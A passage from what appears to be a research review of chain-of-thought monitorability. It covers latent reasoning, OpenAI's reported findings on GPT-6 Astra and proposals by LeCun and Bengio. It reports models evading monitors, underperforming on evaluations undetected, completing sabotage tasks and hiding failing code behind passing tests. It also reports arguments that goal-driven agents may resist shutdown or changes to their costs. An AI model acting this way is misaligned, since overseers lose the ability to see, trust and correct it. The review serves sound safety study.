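The researchers also tried turning the vectors back into words with the logit lens, which passes a vector through the model's output layer to see which tokens score highest. In mathematics, this raised the text monitor's AUROC from 0.81 to about 0.89 for both latent models. SIM-CoT's own decoder reached only about 0.83. Its equations were individually well formed but often repetitive or hard to connect to the problem. On the common-sense questions, it produced the same kind of irrelevant sentence about "people" every time. Training a vector to reconstruct a reasoning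 step therefore did not ensure that the reconstruction would help a monitor.

Written reasoning helped the text monitor most when it contradicted the answer. In mathematics, 79% of the answers that relied on a hint did not match the last calculation, compared with 4% of the others. In one case, the working reached 80 but the model gave the hinted answer of 60. The gap was smaller on the common-sense questions because it is easier to write plausible support for any option. The reasoning for these questions omitted the chosen answer in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of the others. When the researchers paired the hint-reliant answers with reasoning from unrelated questions, the text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

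Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent. The mathematics results support this well. The common-sense results are less reassuring about latent models, because the probes for those models lost much of their accuracy on new questions. The probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, barely above chance, while the probe for written reasoning fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. Small differences between rows mean little, since each figure averages over copies of a model that rely on hints at different rates.

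The experiment also gave the monitors an unusual advantage, because the researchers could label each case by running the same question without the hint. The probe needs such labels for its training examples, and an overseer looking for deception may have no equivalent way to find out which examples are deceptive.

The study used only one small model, and the written solutions averaged two or three steps. Earlier work had also found that latent models could answer common-sense questions just as accurately without their latent vectors, so that task is a weak test of hidden reasoning. We therefore cannot infer from the study how much an overseer would lose if a coding agent replaced thousands of tokens of reasoning with vectors.

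### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, or looping, in its new model GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim, the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. He did not say whether the models used looping, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred back to his statement. Raschka considers looping likely but points out that a model could also reach twice GPT-4's depth by adding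 ordinary layers.

A twofold difference in depth between Astra and GPT-4 would rule out very long hidden calculations between tokens. Astra could still do more than twice as much useful reasoning as GPT-4 before writing anything, because a better-trained model can use the same depth more effectively. To measure this reasoning, researchers need to test no-CoT capability, which is what the model can do without written reasoning.

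*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that total depth matters more than how a model reaches it. A model that runs 32 layers twice need not be harder to monitor than one that runs 64 different layers once, and might be slightly easier because the repeated layers share weights. But the article also raises a worry specific to looping. If OpenAI had trained the model to work with many loops and limited the number for now, it could easily increase the number later. Other critics objected to the precedent because they think no developer should give up any monitorability for better performance.

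The evidence that Astra is harder to monitor is stronger in OpenAI's own tests than in the reports about its architecture. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations undetected and could sometimes complete sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

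The company found no evidence of hidden messages within ordinary-looking reasoning. It suggested that the risk might therefore be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That limit would be useful, but some harmful actions, such as deciding to edit a test file, need very little reasoning.

Astra did better than its predecessor in other safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, a model that revealed less would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the limits of monitoring.

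This evidence does not show that looping is why Astra writes less. Astra and Sol differ in many ways, and OpenAI has not released versions of Astra that differ only in the number of loops. Raschka thinks more capable models make fewer mistakes and need fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, for instance, uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance. Greater capability may explain Astra's shorter output, but a monitor has less to read either way.

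The dispute did at least produce an example of public reporting. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI's results let outsiders see that the baseline is weakening, though they do not establish why.

### Testing one model with different numbers of loops

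*Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, November 2026) presents a looped model with open weights, along with a research version in which people can vary the number of loops. The research version makes a cleaner comparison possible because its weights are the same at every loop count, so differences between its results come from looping and not from training data or model size.

The main model, Inkling 2 Mini, has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them for each token. It runs its middle layers three times, which raises the computation per token to the equivalent of 5.4 billion parameters, about 60% more than a single pass. It leads open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark, completing 48.2% of tasks.

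The company measured no-CoT capability in the research model as a time horizon. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to estimate this. Researchers find out how long people take to answer each question with a calculator, pencil and paper, and then estimate the difficulty at which the model gets half the questions right without writing any reasoning. Where human times are unavailable, Redwood uses estimates from a language model. Its second measure of difficulty is the smallest number of reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to answer correctly.

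Thinking Machines Lab reports that the research model's horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass through the looped layers to 37 seconds with three, so more loops let it solve harder problems without writing anything. That horizon is still short compared with the hours of work people give coding agents, and the model would still need to write intermediate steps for most of that work.

On a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning, the model kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it was trained with. This makes the worry about operators increasing the number of loops more plausible, since doing so could give a model more hidden reasoning ability without retraining. Extra loops also improved results on long documents, but not on several tests of factual knowledge, which depends mainly on how many parameters a model has.

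The chain of thought became shorter as the number of loops increased, but it remained legible. An overseer would also need to measure how much of the model's reasoning it covers, since a short, clear explanation can still leave out steps.

The model's results on tests of agentic sabotage did not trend upward with more loops. This is evidence against the idea that looping itself quickly makes a model more dangerous. But the model is small, and the company tested only a limited set of loop counts and tasks. The results do not show what would happen if reinforcement learning taught a larger model to rely on many more loops.

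### Ordinary training also raises no-CoT capability

A developer can make reasoning less visible without changing the architecture. In November 2026, researchers at OpenAI studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability, two proxies for monitorability. CoT controllability is how well a model can deliberately change its written reasoning. A model that could do this when it detected that it was being monitored could make itself look safer than it was.

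OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models become more capable without a chain of thought as the base model's perplexity falls, and that some architectural changes increase this capability further. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling their chains of thought. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to do this, which was reassuring, but the limitation may be temporary.

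The link with perplexity makes sense because ordinary text often gives answers without the working. To predict the number after "17 × 24 =", a model must give 408 a high probability even if the document never shows the calculation. Training therefore rewards the model for doing as much of the working as it can internally. A large enough improvement at this kind of prediction could reduce the need for written reasoning in a conventional transformer too.

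In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also reports a strong correlation between base models' perplexities and the no-CoT capabilities of their fine-tuned versions. Correlation alone does not show how much of the effect comes from lower perplexity, since newer models tend to differ in other ways too. Draganover asks developers to publish both figures, which would let outsiders check whether a new architecture adds more hidden reasoning than its perplexity would predict.

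These proxies do not measure monitorability directly. A model may be able to solve a problem without writing out its reasoning and still write a complete explanation. It may also be able to control its chain of thought but never use that ability to mislead. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation but concludes that the results together indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

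The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. Asking developers to avoid looped transformers is therefore not enough to preserve today's advantage. Overseers would also need to test each new model and keep other ways to inspect it, such as probes.

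### Training a model to be monitorable

Training might reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model for writing reasoning that helps predict its output. The method needs no labels for bad behaviour. It also needs no feedback from a monitor, which matters because a model rewarded for passing a particular monitor's checks can learn to satisfy that monitor without becoming easier to oversee.

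The system samples several chains of thought for the same prompt x and asks how likely each output o would be after each chain. The reward for one chain z and its output is

[log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′) over all the sampled chains z′)] / length of o

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the only other chain. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59. If both chains contain the same empty phrases and give the output a probability of 0.5, the reward is zero.

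The average of this reward over many samples estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. The researchers concentrate the training on the least informative three-quarters of the chains, so that the model can't raise its score only by improving reasoning that was already clear. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, which discourages it from giving familiar phrases a new meaning that only it can use.

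The first test began with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that the researchers had trained to use shorter reasoning. A language-model judge rated each chain from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage, and the researchers combined the ratings into a monitorability score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, that training had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens.

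| Test set | Lost monitorability recovered | Token saving kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The gains extended to subjects outside the training set, but they were smallest for competition mathematics, where the reasoning is likely to matter most. The researchers found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control its chain of thought on GPQA after accounting for length.

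A second experiment used a seven-billion-parameter model that had learned to pass the visible tests of programming tasks while concealing that its programs failed other tests. A monitor initially caught 1.4% of these cases. After the new training, it caught 37.4%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model just for writing chains of about the same length raised detection to only 3.9%, so most of the improvement did not come from extra words.

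Without the penalty on changing what the chains mean, the monitor caught 54.5% of the concealed failures, but its false-alarm rate rose to 20.1%. The full method made the warnings more useful, although the monitor still missed more than three-fifths of the concealed failures. An overseer would need another safeguard for failures as serious as a stolen password or a deleted database.

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded. It improved the prediction of unsafe behaviour from both written reasoning and activations on three benchmarks. The method may make the written reasoning a clearer account of the strategy the model was already using, or it may lead the model to switch to a strategy that is easier to explain. Both could help an overseer, but only the first reveals more about the original behaviour.

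A chain that stated the final answer without explaining it could still receive a high reward, because the answer would be much more likely after that chain than after the others. The higher coverage ratings suggest that the models did more than state the answer in the tests, but they do not show that a more capable model would always reveal the reason that mattered to an overseer.

The same reward would not work for CODI as designed. The prompt determines CODI's latent vectors, so every sample for that prompt has the same vectors and the reward is always zero. Designers could sample the vectors from a probability distribution, which would bring them closer to explicit latent variables. Ferreira and colleagues propose the more direct option of reserving some of the latent vectors and training them specifically to support monitoring. The overseer would then have to decide in advance what those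 vectors should reveal.

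## LeCun's planning architecture and goals written as cost terms

LeCun has proposed an architecture in which a separate cost module represents the agent's goals. The agent predicts the outcomes of different courses of action, the cost module scores each outcome, and the agent follows the course with the lowest total cost. If the agent took too many risks near people, an overseer could look up the cost assigned to those risks and raise it. With a language model, an overseer has to infer the goals from the model's behaviour, activations or written reasoning.

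LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes how the parts of such an agent should fit together and leaves the details of several open.

### The components

| Component | What it does | Where its behaviour comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Turns sensor readings into a representation of the current state | Training |
| World model | Predicts the states that would follow from a series of actions | Training |
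| Actor | Searches for a series of actions with a low cost | Search, with trained networks for quick reactions |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is | The designers, who fix it |
| Critic | Predicts the intrinsic costs still to come | Training |
| Configurator | Adjusts the other components for the task at hand | Training, by a method not yet specified |

LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to O'Brien (2026), in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*. The cost of a predicted state s is a weighted sum:

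C(s) = u₁ · IC₁(s) + u₂ · IC₂(s) + … + v₁ · TC₁(s) + v₂ · TC₂(s) + …

The IC terms are the fixed intrinsic costs, and the TC terms come from the trainable critic. The configurator sets the weights u and v. A robot's intrinsic costs might penalise damage, a low battery and being close to extreme heat. LeCun also suggests social terms, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as an intrinsic cost.

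The architecture includes a critic because simulating the distant future takes too much computation. A short-term memory stores past states and their intrinsic costs, and the critic learns to predict later costs from earlier states. If a robot has often run out of power an hour after leaving its charger with a low battery, the critic can assign a cost to leaving in that state, so the robot doesn't have to simulate the hour.

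### How the agent chooses an action

1. Perception estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a series of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state after each action.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.
6. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, observes the result and plans again.

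Control engineers have used this procedure, model-predictive control, for decades. LeCun's version differs in that the world model and part of the cost are learned. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can improve its actions by following the gradient of the cost back through the world model, much as an Energy-Based Transformer improves a prediction by following the gradient of its energy. When the choices are discrete, the actor can use tree search instead.

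LeCun calls this planning Mode 2. It takes a lot of computation, so the agent also has a Mode 1, in which a policy network maps the current state directly to an action. The policy network learns by copying the actions that planning chose. This resembles distilling an energy function into a language model, and the resulting network is just as hard to edit. In Mode 1 the agent doesn't use the world model or the cost module, so raising a cost has no effect until the policy network is retrained on new plans. An overseer would need to know which mode produced each action.

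### Joint-embedding predictive architectures

For the world model, LeCun proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to predict every leaf moving in the wind, which is nearly impossible and rarely useful. A JEPA predicts only a summary of what comes next. One encoder turns the past, x, into a representation s_x, and another turns the future, y, into s_y. A predictor then estimates s_y from s_x and a latent variable z, which stands for whatever the past does not determine. The energy is the prediction error:

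E(x, y, z) = distance between s_y and Pred(s_x, z)

LeCun's example is a car approaching a fork in the road, where z represents whether it goes left or right. Suppose the representation is just the car's sideways position, the predictor gives −3 for left and +3 for right, and the energy is the squared difference between the predicted and actual positions. If the car ends up at −2.8, the energy is 0.04 with z = left and 33.64 with z = right. The model takes the lower value and infers that the car went left. If the car ends up at 0, between the two roads, the energy is 9 for both values of z, which marks the outcome as implausible.

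A JEPA is energy-based in a broader sense than the models discussed so far, because LeCun does not require its energy to be converted into a probability. This avoids the partition function but leaves an overseer without a likelihood for each outcome. LeCun also calls the agent's cost an energy, but it measures something different from the JEPA's energy. For example, a crash may have a low JEPA energy because it is easy to predict, but a very high cost.

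Training has to prevent both encoders from always outputting the same vector whatever their inputs, which would make the prediction error zero for every possible future. LeCun recommends training the representations to carry as much information as possible about their inputs while limiting the information in z. One method, VICReg, keeps the representations informative by making each component vary across examples and keeping it uncorrelated with the others.

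A JEPA's predictions are vectors, so people can't watch them as they can the predictions of a model that generates video. The encoder may also have dropped a detail because it was hard to predict, even though it matters for safety. LeCun suggests adding small networks that predict variables known to be relevant, which makes the representation more likely to retain them. An overseer could also read those networks' outputs, but only for variables that someone had thought to include.

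### Guardrails as cost terms

In the lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) says AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". A task objective measures how far a predicted outcome is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which he describes as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", apply to every predicted state. In a planner that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, they apply at each level.

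*Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* presents his case against fine-tuning. Developers can fine-tune a language model on the questions people usually ask, but these are a tiny share of all possible prompts, and someone can always find a prompt outside that set that makes the model misbehave. An objective-driven system can only produce an answer by minimising its objective, which includes the guardrails, so they are part of every decision.

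Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a packing table. The task cost is 1 for each second until delivery, and the guardrail cost is 20 for each second spent within a metre of a person.

| Plan | Seconds to delivery | Seconds near a person | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight past a worker | 10 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Take a detour | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
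| Wait for the worker to leave | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

The robot takes the detour. A supervisor can see that the guardrail ruled out the direct route and can predict the effect of changing it. At a guardrail cost of 2 per second, the direct route would total 14, and the robot would take it.

A robot with a finite guardrail cost will therefore sometimes violate the guardrail. Even at 20 per second, it would pass close to the worker if a fallen shelf made both the detour and the wait longer than 50 seconds. An infinite cost would forbid this, but the designers would then have to decide what the robot does when no plan is allowed, just as they would have to decide what happens when a strict filter rejects every reply.

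### How a harmful plan can have the lowest cost

The planner minimises the predicted cost, which can differ from the real cost. If the world model wrongly predicts that the worker will walk away, the direct route has a predicted cost of 10 and the robot takes it. Planning again after each action gives the robot a chance to stop if it detects in time that the worker hasn't moved.

Latent variables let the world model represent both possibilities. If the model assigns a 10% chance to the worker staying, the direct route has an average cost of 10 + 0.1 · 40 = 14, and the robot still chooses it over the detour. If the true chance is 30%, the average cost is 22 and the detour is better. A planner that minimises average cost therefore needs calibrated probabilities, which a JEPA's energy does not supply. LeCun suggests sampling the latent variable z from a distribution based on the penalty that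 limits z's information during training, but that penalty does not guarantee calibration.

The planner could instead prepare for the worst case, in which the direct route has a cost of 50. This is safer but harder to compute. With two possibilities at each of 20 steps, every plan has about a million possible futures, so the planner has to sample them and may miss the harmful one. If it considers enough possibilities, almost any movement could hurt someone, so the robot might never leave its charger.

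The guardrail can fail even when the world model's predictions are correct, because it depends on a detector that recognises a nearby person in the predicted representation. If the detector misses crouching workers, the guardrail assigns zero cost to driving close to them.

Searching through many plans makes such mistakes more likely to affect the chosen plan. Suppose the actor considers 200 routes that are quicker than the detour but pass too close to someone, and the detector independently misses 1% of such routes. The chance that it misses at least one is 87%, and the actor will then choose a missed route. With ten such routes, the chance is about 10%. Errors on similar routes are not independent in practice, but an actor that follows gradients can also move directly towards the detector's mistakes.

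World-model errors are easier for an overseer to find than detector errors. If the model predicts that a worker will leave and the worker stays, the next observation contradicts the prediction, and the overseer can log the mismatch. If the detector misses a crouching worker in both the prediction and the later camera image, there is no mismatch to log. The overseer then needs an independent check, such as a separate proximity sensor, to find the error.

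The critic's learned estimate of later costs can also be wrong. Suppose the planner looks 20 seconds ahead and considers leaving the box in front of a fire exit. Nothing bad happens within 20 seconds, and if the agent has no stored experience of fires, nothing in the critic's training would lead it to add a cost. The plan therefore scores well even if the intrinsic cost is fixed and correct.

### Objections to the cost module

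In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes objects that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's examples include hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that minimises "hunger", measured by its battery level, has a reason to prevent people from withholding electricity. Byrnes argues that removing these three terms would not solve the problem, because many useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give an agent reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence.

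The social terms have a different problem. Byrnes imagines people labelling video frames for whether someone nearby is happy or in pain, and developers training a classifier on the labels and freezing it inside the intrinsic cost. A capable agent could then get a very low cost by keeping people on heroin while they thanked it. It might also discover that videos with certain odd textures make the classifier give extreme scores. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent can't drift towards bad behaviour, but freezing the classifier also preserves its mistakes.

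Byrnes describes two failures of generalisation, one in the classifier and one in the critic. In both cases, the agent's own search for low-cost plans leads it to unfamiliar situations where the learned component is wrong. LeCun only sketched the agent's design, and Byrnes acknowledges having to guess at the details. Still, the warehouse example shows that the basic mechanism doesn't require a superintelligent agent.

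A fixed cost term also works only if its input keeps the same meaning. If the encoder keeps learning, the part of the representation that once indicated a nearby person may come to indicate something else, and the unchanged guardrail formula would penalise the wrong thing. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises a similar objection, asking how designers could reliably point to anything in a world model that keeps shifting. Designers could freeze the encoder, which limits learning, or retest the guardrails after each update, which takes work.

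The configurator may be the weakest part of the safety case. LeCun calls it the "most mysterious" module and leaves open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals. The configurator also sets the weights in the cost formula. In the warehouse example, lowering the guardrail's effective cost from 20 to 2 sent the robot past the worker. LeCun recognises the danger and suggests letting the configurator change the intrinsic cost only in simple ways, such as reweighting its terms. This restriction would not be enough unless the designers also set a minimum weight for each guardrail.

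*Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* is nevertheless optimistic about inspection. If people can decode the world model's states, they can check a plan for catastrophic outcomes before the agent acts. They also have a causal explanation for each action: the agent predicted it would lead to a low-cost state. But the essay warns that these benefits depend on the modules staying separate. If developers train the modules together, the world model or configurator could start to influence actions in ways that the cost module does not show.

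### LeCun's replies

Yoshua Bengio's answer to such problems is to build a system without goals, whereas LeCun prefers to give systems goals and correct them through experience. In the interview with Fridman, he accepts that guardrails will have unintended consequences and that there is no "silver bullet" or mathematical proof of safety. He says developers would notice when a guardrail produced unexpected behaviour and fix it. He compares this with turbojets, which became extremely reliable through decades of refinement rather than through a general theory of safe engines.

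LeCun also argues that a small mistake in a guardrail would not be fatal. He expects progress to be gradual, and he thinks developers will learn to build guardrails for systems about as intelligent as a cat before they build more capable ones. Safe systems could also help contain any that went wrong. On power-seeking, he says that a desire to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in some social animals, and that developers need not include it.

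This last reply doesn't address instrumental convergence, in which an agent seeks power because it helps with another goal. The case for gradual correction is stronger, at least for something like the warehouse robot, whose near misses people can see and whose guardrails they can fix overnight. The turbojet comparison is less helpful for capable planners, because an engine doesn't search for conditions its designers failed to test. Correction also requires the agent to let people change its costs, which Byrnes argues it may have a reason to resist. LeCun writes in his paper that the intrinsic cost must not be open to external modification, so the design would have to distinguish tampering from legitimate repair.

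LeCun agrees that both the objective and the world model can be wrong. He would use reinforcement learning to adjust them when a plan's result differs from the prediction, and have the agent explore, as in play, situations where its world model is inaccurate. These methods should help most with prediction errors, since a guardrail can be wrong even when everything happens as predicted.

### What LeCun and AMI Labs have built

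LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, based in Paris, to develop world models. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion.

The main published work is a series of JEPA models. 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reports on a July 2026 talk by AMI Labs co-founder Pascale Fung and lists V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 (2025), LeWorldModel and VL-JEPA. It credits the series with leading results in learning visual representations, planning robot actions and understanding video. It also says JEPA models are smaller, faster and more robust to noise than world models that generate every pixel.

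Fung argued that a hallucination in text may be harmless, while the same kind of error in a robot could cause a collision. A planner's guardrails also depend on accurate predictions, and JEPA models still make mistakes about basic physics. On IntPhys 2, which tests understanding of principles such as objects continuing to exist when out of sight, humans scored nearly perfectly and generative models scored at most 55.6%. The JEPA model did better than the general-purpose models but worse than humans. Tech Times reported that May 2026 preprints from LeCun's circle supported JEPA's training target but showed that current models were brittle.

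NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, developed with LeCun, for correcting a world model during planning, for instance when an object is lighter than expected. This could prevent accidents caused by wrong predictions. If the updates changed the representation, however, developers would have to retest the guardrail detectors.

These results don't show how well guardrail costs work. LeCun's 2022 paper proposes them without testing them, and the benchmarks in Fung's talk measure understanding of the physical world. A planner can also reach its goals well without guardrails. A useful test would give the planner a learned guardrail, increase the number of plans it considers, and count how often the chosen plan actually breaks the rule. If violations rose with more search, the planner would be exploiting the guardrail's mistakes.

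AMI Labs has said little about how it will use the technology. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' vice-president for world models, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase" and was not discussing product plans. It had explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Begeek's *World models* (2026) reports that even some partners and suppliers of world-model companies do not know exactly what the companies are planning, and suggests that the silence is meant to keep competitors away. Outsiders have no AMI Labs product whose cost terms they could examine.

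### Comparison with language models

People can read a language model's instructions and written plans, but its behaviour also depends on tendencies spread through its weights. When LeCun's agent plans in Mode 2, the cost function determines its choice, and an overseer can see how much each term contributed. The meaning of a term may still be unclear. A learned cost called "person nearby" is a number computed from unlabelled vectors, so it needs the same testing as a named unit in a concept bottleneck.

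Goals are easiest to read when they refer to something a sensor measures directly, such as the force in a robot's arm. An engineer can write that cost term by hand and check it. An assistant that works with documents and code would need cost terms for things like misleading a customer, and those would have to come from trained classifiers. LeCun's objection to fine-tuning then applies to the classifiers too, since their training examples also cover a tiny share of the situations where they will be used.

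Language models can already be given separate cost terms by adding energy functions. LeCun says in the interview that the reward models developers use for fine-tuning are very similar to his planning objective, and that using them for planning would be more efficient. A world model could improve on scoring a reply's text by predicting the reply's consequences. If an agent proposes to delete a folder that holds the only backup, the command may pass a check of its text, but an accurate world model would predict the loss of the backup. A fair comparison would also let the language model predict the consequences of its commands, and would use the same scorer for both systems.

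The design could also make reasoning harder to read. LeCun expects future chatbots to search for a good answer in an abstract representation, then use a simple autoregressive decoder to put it into words. An overseer would have a score for the planned answer but no written record of the reasoning that led to it. Developers could train a second decoder to describe the plan, but its descriptions might be as unreliable as those of SIM-CoT's decoder.

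## Bengio's Scientist AI and explanations held as latent variables

Yoshua Bengio, a machine learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, would build an AI system without goals, whereas LeCun would give it goals that people can read and edit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities. Its world model generates theories about what caused the observations. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories and weighted by how probable each one is.

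The proposal assumes that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to affect the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could only report probabilities, and its training would give it no reason to prefer one outcome to another. It would also keep no memory between questions. Unlike most latent-variable models, it would give an overseer hidden causes stated in ordinary language, each with a posterior probability.

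### Separating a claim from its source

A language model learns from what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose a supplier claims on its website that a valve can withstand 200 bar. The Scientist AI would record as fact only that the supplier made this claim. Whether the claim is true would be a latent variable. The claim being true is one possible cause of the supplier making it, and the wish to sell valves is another.

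If a valve has a 60% prior probability of meeting the rating, and a supplier claims that it does 90% of the time when this is true and 30% of the time when it is false, Bayes' rule gives the claim a probability of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%. If nine equally reliable websites independently make the same claim, the probability rises to almost 100%. If all nine copied the supplier, it stays at about 82%. The model therefore has to explain why each source made the claim as well as count the sources.

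*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of preparing training data called contextualisation. Measurements, program outputs and proofs enter the data as facts, while almost everything else enters as a record that a named source said something at a certain time. For each record, a component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that could account for it, one of which must always be that the claim is true. The main network, the Predictor, then gives each statement a probability, so it is trained to estimate whether statements are true even in subjects where the data contain only people's claims.

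A statement's probability of being true does not depend on how it is worded, whereas the probability that a language model gives to a written chain of thought does. An overseer could calculate how likely a whole argument is to be right by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each given the ones before it.

### How a guardrail would use the probability of harm

Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible interpretation of that rule, and block the action if the probability is too high. This check applies to a finished proposal, unlike the guardrail costs in LeCun's planner.

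Suppose an agent at a chemical plant wants to run the valve at 180 bar. The valve will burst half the time if the supplier's claim is false and never if it is true. The claim has an 18% chance of being false, so the probability of a burst is 0.18 × 0.5, or 9%. A system that kept only the most likely explanation would assume the supplier was right, report no risk and approve the action.

In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds one. If the plant has a 0.1% chance of a burst anyway, approving the action raises the odds about a hundredfold. This comparison matters when harm is likely whatever the system does. For a very ill patient, a fixed limit on the probability of harm would block all advice, including advice that lowers the risk.

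The guardrail would be expensive because an operator would have to build and run a second model. Bengio and colleagues say this model must be at least as capable as the system it guards.

### Sampling explanations in proportion to a score

The valve example has only two explanations, but a real observation may have too many to list, which makes the exact posterior impossible to compute. Bengio and colleagues suggest approximating it with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example by writing an explanation one token at a time. It is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score that need not be normalised.

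For an explanation z of an observation x, the score is the prior times the likelihood:

R(z) = p(z) · p(x | z)

The score R(z) is easy to compute for one explanation z. Its negative logarithm is an energy, so the scores define an energy-based model over explanations. The model's partition function is the sum of R(z) over all explanations, which equals p(x). Dividing R(z) by this sum gives the posterior probability of z. Normalising the energy-based model and computing p(x) in the latent-variable model both require this sum, which is hard to compute.

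A GFlowNet can learn without computing that sum. If q is the sampler and a and b are two explanations, one suitable training loss is

loss = [ log(q(a) / q(b)) − log(R(a) / R(b)) ]²

The loss is zero when the sampler produces a and b in the same ratio as their scores. The partition function cancels, as it does in any comparison of two energies.

In the valve example, the score is 0.54 for "the claim is true" and 0.12 for "the claim is false", a ratio of 4.5. The energies are 0.62 and 2.12. A sampler that picks each explanation half the time has a loss of 2.26, and one that picks "true" 99% of the time has a loss of 9.55. The loss reaches zero only when the sampler picks "true" 82% of the time and "false" 18% of the time, which is the exact posterior. Reinforcement learning that maximised only the average score would make the sampler pick "true" every time, and the guardrail would then miss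 the 9% risk.

Researchers call this approach amortised inference, because most of the computation happens once, during training. Afterwards, the sampler can generate an explanation as quickly as a language model generates text, without a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run for each question.

### Early experiments on language models

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), a group that included Bengio, had already tried this on ordinary language models. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* treats the chain of thought as a latent variable z between a question x and an answer y. It scores each chain by the probability that the original language model gives to the question, chain and answer together. The loss adds up comparisons like the one above, each between a chain of thought and the same chain stopped earlier.

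In the first test, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had to generate random whole numbers up to 100. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, taught it to give valid numbers but did not remove the bias, because every valid number earned the same reward. With GFlowNet training, the KL divergence between the model's outputs and a uniform distribution fell from 3.37 to below 0.0001.

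In another test, GPT-2 Large had to write the fourth sentence of a five-sentence story, given the other four. GPT-4 rated the results 3.4 on average, compared with 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning on the same stories and 2.4 with prompting alone.

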